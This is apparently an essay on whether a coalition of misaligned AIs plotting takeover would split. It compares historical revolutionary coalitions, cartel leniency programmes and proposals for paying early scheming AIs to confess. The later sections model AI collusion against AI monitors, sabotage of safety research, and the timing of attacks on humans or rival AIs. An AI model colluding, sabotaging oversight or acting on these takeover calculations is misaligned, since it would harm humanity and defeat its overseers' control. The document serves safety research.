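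The Left SRs got what they most wanted, a law that gave the land to the people who worked it. But their work in the villages gave the Bolsheviks a foothold there, so the Bolsheviks needed them less. In March 1918 the Left SRs left the government to protest the peace with Germany, but they kept their posts in the soviets and the Cheka, the political police.

On 6 July two Left SRs assassinated the German ambassador, hoping to restart the war. Cambridge University Library's *6 July* states that the party expected this to lead to the Bolsheviks' removal from power. Cinnella thinks the Left SRs only wanted to force the Bolsheviks to fight Germany, and hoped to remain their allies. Cinnella's view fits better with what the Left SRs did next. Their Cheka detachment of about 800 men in Moscow mostly stayed in its buildings until the Latvian Riflemen, the troops most loyal to Lenin, shelled it the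 next day.

The Left SRs were at the height of their popularity and had majorities in several rural soviets. The Bolsheviks dissolved those soviets by force, expelled Left SRs from the others and imprisoned the party's leaders.

The old regime gained nothing from the quarrel, and the Bolsheviks killed the deposed tsar and his family that same month. Other enemies of the Bolsheviks may have benefited slightly. The Left SR who commanded the eastern front seized Simbirsk and died when his troops refused to follow him. Anti-Bolshevik forces captured the city on 22 July, but the Red Army retook it in September.

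### Iran's clerics, liberals and leftists

Ayatollah Khomeini's coalition against the Shah included clerics, liberals, communists and left-wing guerrillas. Most of his allies did not want clerics to govern. Khomeini had argued for clerical rule in lectures in 1970, but he didn't campaign on it, and he told people who asked that religious leaders had no wish to rule. Abolhassan Banisadr, who advised him in Paris and later became Iran's first president, said in an interview published by Ynet that Khomeini had accepted everything his advisers told him and announced it "like Koranic verses".

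No group had a monopoly on force when the Shah fell in February 1979. His army was in disarray, the guerrillas had weapons, and Tehran alone had about 1,500 revolutionary committees. Khomeini made the liberal Mehdi Bazargan prime minister, but a separate Revolutionary Council had the final say, according to Iran Chamber Society. In May, Khomeini founded the Revolutionary Guards as a counterweight to the army and the armed left. The Guards began with about 6,000 members and grew into a full military force.

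Khomeini's supporters then removed their partners one after another.

| Date | Partner | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 1979 | National Democratic Front, a secular party | The authorities banned it |
| November 1979 | Bazargan's government | It resigned after failing to free the American embassy staff whom militants had taken hostage |
| January 1980 | Muslim People's Republic Party, a moderate Islamic party | The authorities banned it |
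| June 1981 | President Banisadr | Parliament impeached him, and he fled abroad |
| 1981–82 | People's Mujahedin, an armed Islamic left-wing group | The government executed 2,665 people in under six months, about 90 percent of them Mujahedin |
| Early 1983 | Tudeh, the communist party | The authorities arrested its leaders |

In the formal model of successive expulsions, a weak partner refuses to help expel another if it would be expelled next, but Iran's weaker partners often failed to protect each other. Ali Reza Nobari, who ran the central bank under Banisadr, said in an interview with Hooglund and Stork (1982), *We Started to Feel Cold Sweat on Our Brows*, that Banisadr's supporters had formed a "very natural" alliance with progressive clerics against people like Bazargan, who opposed nationalising the banks. They found themselves on the same side as Bazargan only after the militants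 took the hostages.

Foreign threats made it harder for the weaker partners to resist. Nobari's group feared a coup and foreign attack, and thought an open split with Khomeini would leave the country defenceless. Banisadr recalled Khomeini telling him that the hostage-taking had united the people and that their opponents did not dare to act. Iraq's invasion in September 1980 had a similar effect. A common enemy can therefore hold a coalition together while its strongest member gains power over the rest. By the time Banisadr's supporters were ready to resist, they had "nobody", in Nobari's words, while Khomeini's side had the clergy and the street fighters.

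The monarchy never came back. The Shah died in exile in 1980, and a coup plot by supporters of his last prime minister failed the same year. Iraq took some territory but had lost almost all of it by early 1982.

### The rebels who overthrew Mobutu

In October 1996 a rebel alliance led by Laurent-Désiré Kabila rose against Mobutu Sese Seko, who had ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) since 1965. The rebels advanced more than 1,500 kilometres in seven months and overthrew him. They depended heavily on a regional coalition led by Rwanda, which wanted to stop the perpetrators of the 1994 genocide from attacking it from Zaire. According to *Why Comrades Go to War* (Georgetown University in Qatar), the partners hoped for a new regional order of peace and security.

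Kabila became president in May 1997, and the Rwandan officer James Kabarebe became chief of staff of the new Congolese army. Kabarebe's appointment gave Rwanda some assurance that Kabila would do what it wanted, but it also meant that Rwanda could probably remove him. Distrust became so severe that weapons checks were common even at cabinet meetings, Afridesk reports.

In late July 1998 Kabila ordered all foreign troops out of Congo. African Arguments' *Africa's Great War Internal Dynamics* (2011) describes the order as hasty and meant to catch the Rwandans off guard. Rwanda and Uganda then backed a new rebellion against him, while Angola, which had also belonged to the coalition that defeated Mobutu, sent troops to save him. The war drew in nine governments in the region. Verhoeven and Roessler, in *When Comrades Go to War*, estimate that the two Congo wars killed more than four million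 people.

Philip Roessler and Harry Verhoeven interviewed many of the main participants for their book on the break-up. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2018), they explain that growing suspicion and poor communication led the allies to turn on each other, and then they all rushed to seize the spoils. This is close to Fearon's gunslingers, who may shoot because each fears the other will shoot first. Tamm's *In the Balance* traces how the new rebel coalition also split, into rival groups with different foreign sponsors, and argues that the way sponsors distributed their support best explains which groups stayed together.

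Mobutu couldn't benefit from any of this, because he had died in exile almost a year before Kabila's order.

### An alliance that survived victory

The African National Congress (ANC) fought apartheid in South Africa together with the Communist Party and, later, the trade union federation COSATU. The three remained allies after the ANC came to power in 1994. In 1996 the government adopted a market-friendly economic plan that the Communist Party and COSATU opposed, but it didn't ban them or imprison their leaders. In 2007 both backed Jacob Zuma when he defeated President Thabo Mbeki for the leadership of the ANC.

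Many communists were also ANC members and sat in parliament for it, so the two partners were hard to tell apart. Their shared guerrilla force became part of the national army in 1994, so neither had a separate army to use against the other. Elections and courts also made it fairly safe to leave, and the Communist Party's leaders didn't have to flee the country when the party decided in 2024 to run against the ANC in local elections.

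South Africa's old regime also kept far more than the tsar, the Shah or Mobutu did. White South Africans kept most of their property, and the last apartheid president served as a deputy president until 1996. They got these terms by negotiating while they still controlled the army, not because the winners quarrelled.

One case can't show which of these differences mattered most. AIs might reproduce the overlap in membership if they shared goals or hardware, but they would find it harder to reproduce independent courts.

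### What do larger samples show?

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds of all dictators lost it by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those, or roughly 45 percent of all dictators. This is strong evidence that even the most powerful member of a ruling group has to fear the others. It doesn't show how often coalitions break up after winning power, because many of these dictators inherited an existing regime, and the count misses coalitions that ended when a dictator destroyed his partners and later died in office.

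Svolik's earlier article, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models how a dictator can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense. The allies can deter him by threatening a coup, but the threat stops being credible if he gains enough power. They may also miss their chance to stop him because each leaves the resistance to the others.

In *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* (2016), Roessler argues that African rulers who share power with rival ethnic groups give them the means to stage a coup. Excluding those groups lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. Kabila's expulsion of the Rwandans fits this pattern. Roessler's evidence comes from states where an excluded group could often retreat to its home region and raise an army. An excluded AI could do something similar only if it had hardware that its former partners couldn't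 reach.

But regimes born of violent revolution last unusually long. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way attribute this to the wars that radical new governments provoke. These wars destroyed some of the governments, as in Afghanistan and Cambodia, but left the survivors with a united leadership, loyal security forces and no strong rivals at home. Way said in a 2022 Democracy Paradox interview, *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes*, that leaders such as Lenin and Mao became stronger because they recklessly made enemies.

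Levitsky and Way measure how long regimes lasted, and a regime can last much longer than the coalition that created it. The Soviet regime survived for over seventy years, but its alliance with the Left SRs lasted less than a year. Levitsky and Way's results therefore don't show that an AI coalition would hold together after a hard fight. They are better evidence about a single party with a common ideology, and so about AIs that already share a goal, than about partners with conflicting aims.

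### Why did the partners join?

Some partners wanted the old regime gone whatever happened to them afterwards. Hooglund and Stork asked Nobari whether he would have joined the revolution if he had known how it would turn out. By then he was in exile, and some of his colleagues were in prison or dead. He said yes, because he thought ending the monarchy mattered more than what had gone wrong since. The Left SRs similarly cared about land reform, which the peasants kept for some time after the party lost power.

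The inequality for joining a coalition can include this motive. Suppose a partner values the fall of the old regime at 0.5, even if it gets none of the spoils, and its help raises the chance of victory from 0.2 to 0.5. Helping is then worth $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ to the partner, even if it is certain its allies will betray it. It joins if the expected harm from joining is less than 0.15.

Other partners misjudged their allies. Banisadr told VOA that he had found it unthinkable that a religious leader would lie to the people, and that he could not imagine a dictatorship like those that followed the French and Russian revolutions. After the Left SRs' defeat, Vladimir Karelin, one of their leaders, admitted that the party had judged the Bolsheviks by its memories of the October Revolution. These explanations may be self-serving, since both men had lost and it is less embarrassing to have been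 too trusting than to have been outmaneuvered. But the Left SRs' passivity in July 1918 suggests that Karelin was telling the truth.

The Left SRs also had no good alternative. They thought opposing the Bolsheviks would help the parties that had delayed land reform and continued the war. Kamkov described his party as caught between the devil and the deep blue sea.

There is less evidence that partners joined because they expected to betray their allies. Kabila struck first, but that doesn't show he had planned to when he accepted Rwanda's help. Nobari's group hoped to influence Khomeini rather than remove him. They thought whoever saw him most often would win his support, so they kept urging Banisadr to visit him.

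### Would AIs have seen it coming?

AIs will know these histories, but some of the people who lost had also studied earlier revolutions. Nobari said his group had looked at how other revolutions went wrong and tried to keep theirs from doing the same. Their main lesson came from Iran in the early 1950s, when a quarrel between Prime Minister Mossadegh and an important cleric weakened the government before a coup overthrew it. They concluded that they must avoid an open split with Khomeini, but avoiding one gave him more time to build his strength. AIs could make the same sort of mistake, although they could probably test their plans against many more cases.

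Better ways of checking promises would have helped in some cases but not others. If Khomeini's allies could have read his intentions as one AI might read another's code, many of them would probably have refused to support him. In Congo, reliable inspection might have calmed both sides' fear of a surprise attack. Inspection would have done little for the Left SRs, who needed someone to enforce their terms. They already had those terms in writing and had heard Trotsky say publicly that the guillotine awaited the revolution's enemies.

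The difference in motives may matter more than foresight. Nobari could lose his position and still be glad that Iran had no king, and many Left SRs later joined the Bolsheviks. An AI with its own goals may get nothing from a world that its former partner controls, even if no humans are left to restrict it. It would have much less reason than a human revolutionary to join a coalition that it expected to betray it, unless it valued its partner's rule in itself or expected humans to shut it down anyway.

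All three coalitions that broke up had their first serious break between about four and fifteen months after victory, when the old ruler could no longer return. These revolutions show that people with incompatible plans for a country can stay together long enough to overthrow its government, even when some of them have good reason to expect betrayal. Because they are well-known revolutions that succeeded, they can't show how often distrust stops a revolution from starting.

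## Could humans split an AI coalition, and would a split help them?

The partners in the Russian, Iranian and Congolese revolutions turned on each other only after the old ruler had lost. Humans facing an AI coalition would want its members to split much earlier, and could encourage this by rewarding any AI that exposed or abandoned its partners.

### Making joint deception difficult

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler, who debated Yudkowsky about AI collusion, lists conditions that make such collusion easier or harder. The AIs he considers answer questions and check each other's answers.

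| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| There are few AIs | There are many AIs |
| It works even when some AIs refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
| The AIs have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Any two AIs can communicate | Information passes through only a few channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little |
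| They all know these facts about their situation | Each knows only part of the situation |

Drexler thinks developers will choose most of the conditions on the right for ordinary practical reasons. Developers get better answers if several different systems make proposals and others look for faults. A system whose objective is to find faults gains by exposing a deceptive proposal, and one honest critic may be enough to catch it. If each of twenty critics had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a false answer, at least one would do so about 88 percent of the time.

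The critics may not be independent, however. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted an essay in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued that good defences could save humans from the takeover described in AI 2027. In the comments, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a version of the independence problem by replying that even thousands of leading AI companies would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added that AIs with completely separate histories could still all be misaligned, and that removing every opportunity for collusion seems extremely hard once they are far more capable than humans.

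AIs used to monitor other AIs could also join the coalition. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a population in which some AIs leave humans a share of their resources and misaligned variants leave nothing. The misaligned variants spread if the share they keep is worth more than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. When AIs do the monitoring, that chance falls as more AIs become misaligned.

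Suppose a variant saves 0.2 by leaving humans nothing and loses 0.5 if caught. If all the monitors are honest, they catch it 80 percent of the time, so it loses 0.4 on average, more than it saves, and dies out. But once more than half the AIs are misaligned, the monitors catch it less than 40 percent of the time, so it loses less than the 0.2 it saves, and misaligned AIs take over the population. Rewards for exposing other AIs would therefore work much better before a plot has many members.

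### Rewarding the first to confess

Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high also have to worry about informers. The US Department of Justice has offered leniency to members of such cartels since 1978, but it received only about one application a year until 1993. It then made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and applications rose to more than one a month. In 1999 Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay $500 million and BASF $225 million for their parts in a worldwide vitamin cartel. Another member, Rhône-Poulenc, had cooperated first and escaped prosecution.

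An offer like this can work even if it is worth less than a share of the takeover. Suppose two AIs each value their share of a planned takeover at 0.25, after allowing for the chance that it fails. Humans offer 0.1 to the first one that confesses and will shut down the other. An AI that fully trusts its partner stays silent. But if it thinks its partner is more than 60 percent likely to confess first, silence is worth less than 0.1. It then does better to confess immediately, and it knows that its partner is making the same calculation.

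It is hard to measure how well leniency works because nobody can count the cartels that escape detection. The economist Nathan Miller reported in 2009 that the number of cartels discovered in the United States rose soon after the 1993 change and later fell below its earlier level. This pattern fits a policy that first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. In a laboratory experiment published in 2012, Maria Bigoni and colleagues found that leniency deterred people from forming cartels, but the cartels that survived kept prices high. When informers received a reward as well as immunity, prices fell to the competitive level.

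AIs would probably need a reward as well as immunity. A company that confesses can go back to its business, but an AI would gain little from immunity if its developer retrained it after learning what it wanted. The offer must also be easy to accept. None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to warn humans, and some saw no easy way to do so.

Large rewards might encourage an AI to start a plot just to betray the others. The Department of Justice addressed this problem in 1993 by refusing leniency to a company that had clearly led the cartel or forced others to join. A similar rule for AIs would leave the ringleader no reason to confess, but its recruits could still do so.

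### Would humans offer enough?

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Finnveden predicted that if no aligned superintelligence opposed them, several misaligned ones would overthrow humanity together and divide up what they won. A commenter called GideonF suggested that one of them might prefer to help humans in return for, say, 80 percent of the reachable universe, instead of splitting it three ways with other AIs. Even if the three AIs were certain to win together, the defector would expect a larger share by siding with humans if their joint chance of beating the other two was above about 42 percent.

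Ruthenis, who wrote the story about the two colonising nations, replied that humans can't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that the deal is genuine. He expected the AI to betray them once it no longer needed them. If humans asked for tools to check its promises, he expected it to supply tools with hidden flaws.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked why the AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. One faction that sided with humans could expose all the others. He thought humans might also be the more trustworthy partners, because they are committed to upholding their legal institutions. AIs that are lying and breaking the law to seize power have less reason to believe each other's promises.

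Finnveden supported making offers to AIs but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. He put the chance that humans would credibly offer a large share of all future resources below 50 percent, even if doing so would prevent a takeover, and he thought giving up so much would itself be a serious loss. Beyond some level of AI capability, humans would also probably be unable to judge which faction was telling the truth.

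Davidson pointed out that an AI with modest wants would accept much less, and that a few people could pay it without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden agreed that such an AI might be happy with a large amount of bitcoin. But he thought a few people would struggle to give AIs legal rights that other humans were unlikely to reverse. He also expected AIs to arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, and that humans might well not.

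Davidson thought an AI informer might have proof that people could easily understand, such as a record of another AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's control. Plotters could avoid leaving such proof by choosing a plan too complicated for an informer to explain, but that would at least rule out their simpler plans, which may be the ones most likely to work.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes making AIs offers before they are this powerful. In its scenario, a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q sabotages safety research but can't take over by itself. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable misaligned AI, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to a takeover. Humans could have prevented this with a deal that paid CoCo-Q to show that it was misaligned, stop its sabotage and reveal any secret signals that AIs used to collude.

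CoCo-Q can side with either humans or its successor, CoCo-R. Humans have an advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly. CoCo-R might share some of CoCo-Q's goals or choose to repay its help, but the two can't agree on terms in advance. Redwood Research suggests that developers could also change the training data between models so that the next one is less likely to have the same goals.

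Making deals with early misaligned AIs is more promising than trying to buy off a superintelligence, but the opportunity may be brief. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that capabilities could rise so fast that deals go straight from unnecessary to insufficient. A company may also lack the authority to promise what an AI wants. It can pay money or provide computing power, but it has no right to give away a share of the distant future.

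### What would make a human promise believable?

Under current law, an AI has little reason to expect fair treatment after it confesses. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that a company would replace an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. An AI that foresees this will resist, so humans have more reason to shut it down quickly. Both sides end up in a prisoner's dilemma and attack, although both would prefer peace.

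A general promise of peace wouldn't solve this, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue the other for breaking it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would be enough, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and because it would benefit AIs only at humans' expense.

One proposal would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI could then provide a cure for a disease in return for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. Both sides gain from each deal, and the prospect of many more gives them a reason to keep the peace. If a year of trade is worth 1 to an AI and it values each year 5 percent less than the one before, trading forever is worth 20. If a rebellion had an even chance of success, success would have to be worth more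 than 40 for the AI to prefer rebelling.

Letting AIs own property would give each member of a coalition something of its own to lose. But AIs with property could also pay each other in advance to join a plot. The argument also gets weaker if humans eventually have little to sell to AIs. Salib and Goldstein think this may take longer than many people expect, because even AIs that are better than humans at everything might gain by leaving some tasks to humans.

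Other proposals don't depend on legal rights for AIs. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would have a legal duty to represent the AI's interests. The foundation would keep most of the payment until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a scheme that depends more on particular people keeping their word. The best choice depends on whom the AI trusts, and humans could ask it.

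*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses three reasons an AI might not trust any of these arrangements. The offer might be a test, since developers can fake situations and even train false beliefs into an AI. The AI has no legal right to own anything, so someone might take the payment away later. And the people who made the promise, or their successors, might decide not to keep it.

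Together, these doubts can make an offer worth much less to an AI. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the offer is real, a 70 percent chance that humans will deliver if it is, and a 60 percent chance that the AI will then be able to keep what it receives. Multiplied together, these give about a 34 percent chance of benefiting, so an offer that would be worth 0.3 if it were certain is worth only about 0.1. Humans could offer more, but Redwood Research points out that an implausibly generous offer is harder to believe.

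Quick payments that humans can't reverse would remove some of these doubts. Such payments work best when humans can immediately check what they are buying, such as a demonstration of how the AI sabotaged its work. A promise not to take over is much harder to check. The AI may also be reluctant to negotiate, because showing interest would reveal that it is misaligned. The taxonomy proposes telling every AI to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that negotiating reveals nothing about the AI unless it accepts a deal.

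Safety researchers often have to deceive AIs to find out how they would behave given a chance to seize power. The more realistic these tests are, the less reason an AI has to believe a genuine offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) aims to let AIs trust a company's honest offers. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that people who feel morally obliged to keep such promises have another reason to keep them.

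The leniency programme shows why outside enforcement is useful. In 2003 the Department of Justice granted conditional leniency to Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company that had confessed to taking part in a cartel. The department withdrew it the next year, accusing the company of staying in the cartel after discovering it, and later prosecuted. In 2007 a federal judge dismissed the charges because the company had kept its side of the agreement. An AI today couldn't go to court itself, so it would have to rely on humans to defend its deal.

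*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls better ways to make binding promises "dual-use" because they can support extortion as well as cooperation. An AI that could bind itself to reveal a plot in return for payment could also bind itself to carry one out if humans refused to pay.

### Who gains if the AIs fight?

Humans would gain most from a split before an attack. They would still control the electricity supply and could shut down the other plotters, and an informer with little chance of winning would probably accept a modest reward. Once the fighting had started, humans would need help urgently and have little time to vet it. A defector could then demand 80 percent of everything, and humans would have to trust it not to take the rest.

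The number of pieces the coalition splits into may also matter. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict between two movements that may each have several parts. The movements fight one battle at a time along a line. Each part's chance of winning depends on its strength, and a movement loses when the other has pushed it off the line. The paper is about people who disagree over AI, but the same formula can describe humans fighting a divided group of AIs.

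If the AIs together are four times as strong as humans and both sides are united, humans win 20 percent of the time. If the AIs split into two equal parts, humans win about 14 percent of the time. Each opponent is weaker, but humans now have to beat two, and losing the first battle still finishes humanity. A split helps humans only if it creates more than four parts. With eight, humans win about half the time. The AIs could also divide humans, perhaps by offering one country a separate deal. Two equal groups of humans facing united AIs would win about 12 percent of the time.

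In this model the separate groups of AIs never fight each other. Some sceptics of AI takeover instead expect rival AIs to fight from the start. If each AI wants the whole universe for its own goal, every other AI is a mortal threat, including a newer version of itself with a slightly different goal. Threats also multiply as developers release more systems, so an AI can't put off fighting forever.

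Suppose an AI starts with a 1 percent chance of defeating humans, and this chance doubles each year. If it succeeds, it must then beat every other AI, and all the AIs have an equal chance of winning. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, starting from one, there are about 11 after six years. The AI then has a 64 percent chance of defeating humans and about a 5.6 percent chance of beating both humans and the other AIs, up from 1 percent at the start, so it does better by waiting. But if its chance against humans grows by half each year while the number of AIs doubles, its overall chance falls every year. It then does best to attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail.

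A split would help humans if it led AIs to attack while they were still likely to fail, because a series of failed attacks would serve as a warning. Humans could also prevent some of these attacks by offering each AI a small share of what it hoped to win. An AI with a 1 percent chance of winning everything should accept a safe offer worth 2 percent. A split would come much too late to help humans if the AIs waited until they could defeat humans before fighting each other.

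The AIs could also attack each other before they attack humans. Suppose two AIs each have a 50 percent chance of final victory if both wait and build up strength together. An AI that strikes first raises its chance to 51 percent and cuts its partner's to 10 percent, and if both strike, each has a 20 percent chance. Each AI then does better by striking, whether or not the other strikes. But if striking first gave only a 49 percent chance, neither would gain by attacking a partner that waits. A fight could easily lower the chance by that much if it revealed both AIs to humans, so they have a good reason to postpone it until humans can no longer respond.

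Rival AIs might also join forces against whichever one was closest to winning. Humans would be useful allies as long as they controlled something the AIs needed. But a war between advanced AIs could destroy power stations, farms and hospitals even if neither side meant to harm people. Most humans would have nowhere to go, while the AIs could keep copies of themselves in protected places.

### Can humans play rival AIs against each other?

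Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic about competition. He imagines superintelligences that humans can't punish, each of which controls a different area. Humans can take part of their production elsewhere if the local AI steals too much. The AI therefore takes a moderate amount each period instead of everything at once if

$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T$$

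where $S$ is what it gets by taking everything, $T$ is what it gets each period by taking less, $s$ is what it gets each period after humans have left, and $\delta$ is its discount factor.

If $S$ is 10, $T$ is 7 and $s$ is 4, the AI holds back if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient because they have no natural lifespan.

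If the AIs collude or one dominates, humans can't leave. Thompson thinks a patient AI would still tax them instead of taking everything, because people with nothing produce less. Even if the AI had only one chance to steal, humans could produce only what they needed to live until it paid them in advance. So he expects the worst outcome only if humans can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI cares little about the future. He also thinks humans get worse off at each step, although in his last case a patient AI pays them the full price.

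The main weakness of Thompson's model is that its AIs need human production. Suppose an AI could replace the humans in its area with machines that gave it 8 each period. Then $s$ is 8, and the AI would hold back only if $\delta$ were at least 1.5, which is impossible because $\delta$ is always below 1. Thompson replies that an AI might have better uses for its computing power than doing work humans can do. But humans also use land and energy, and the AI could gain more by taking those than by keeping humans alive to work. The model also leaves out wars between the AIs.

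### The Iroquois between France and Britain

In the early eighteenth century, the Iroquois Confederacy, an alliance of five and later six nations in what is now New York State, lay between two powerful neighbours, French Canada to the north and the British colonies to the east and south. France and Britain were open rivals, so this case tests Thompson's idea of competition better than it tests how an alliance breaks up.

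The Iroquois had already learned that an ally could abandon them. They fought France alongside the English in the 1690s and suffered heavy losses, but England made peace in 1697 and left them to make their own peace with France. In 1701 they promised France that they would stay neutral in its wars with England, and they renewed their friendship with the English. For most of the next half century, they traded with both empires and received gifts from them.

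The Iroquois had bargaining power because they might change sides. In 1753 the Mohawks, one of the Iroquois nations, declared their alliance with the British over, partly because of fraudulent land deals. With another war against France approaching, London told its colonies to repair the relationship. Colonial delegates met the Iroquois at Albany in 1754 and gave them wagonloads of presents.

The Iroquois then helped end the rivalry that had benefited them. About 900 of their warriors joined the British attack on Fort Niagara in 1759, and French Canada surrendered the next year. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut back on gifts and restricted gunpowder supplies, since Britain no longer had to compete with France. In the peace treaty of 1763, which the Iroquois had no part in negotiating, France gave up Canada and its claims to almost all the land east of the Mississippi.

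The Iroquois didn't lose all their influence at once. Many Senecas, from the westernmost Iroquois nation, joined other Indigenous peoples in a war against the British in 1763. Britain restored some of the gifts and tried to keep settlers east of the Appalachian Mountains. In 1768 the Iroquois got more than £10,000 in money and goods for a huge area south of the Ohio River, much of which other nations used. Unlike humans who had lost everything to AIs, the Iroquois could still bargain after one empire had won, because they could still fight and Britain wanted to avoid another expensive war.

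The next war between their powerful neighbours was a disaster for the Iroquois. When the American colonies rebelled against Britain in 1775, both sides sought Iroquois help. Most of the Oneidas and Tuscaroras supported the Americans, while most of the other four nations eventually sided with Britain, so Iroquois fought each other. In 1779 an American army destroyed about 40 Iroquois towns. In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain gave Iroquois land to the United States without mentioning the Iroquois. Even the Oneidas, who had chosen the winning side, had lost most of their land to New York State by 1788.
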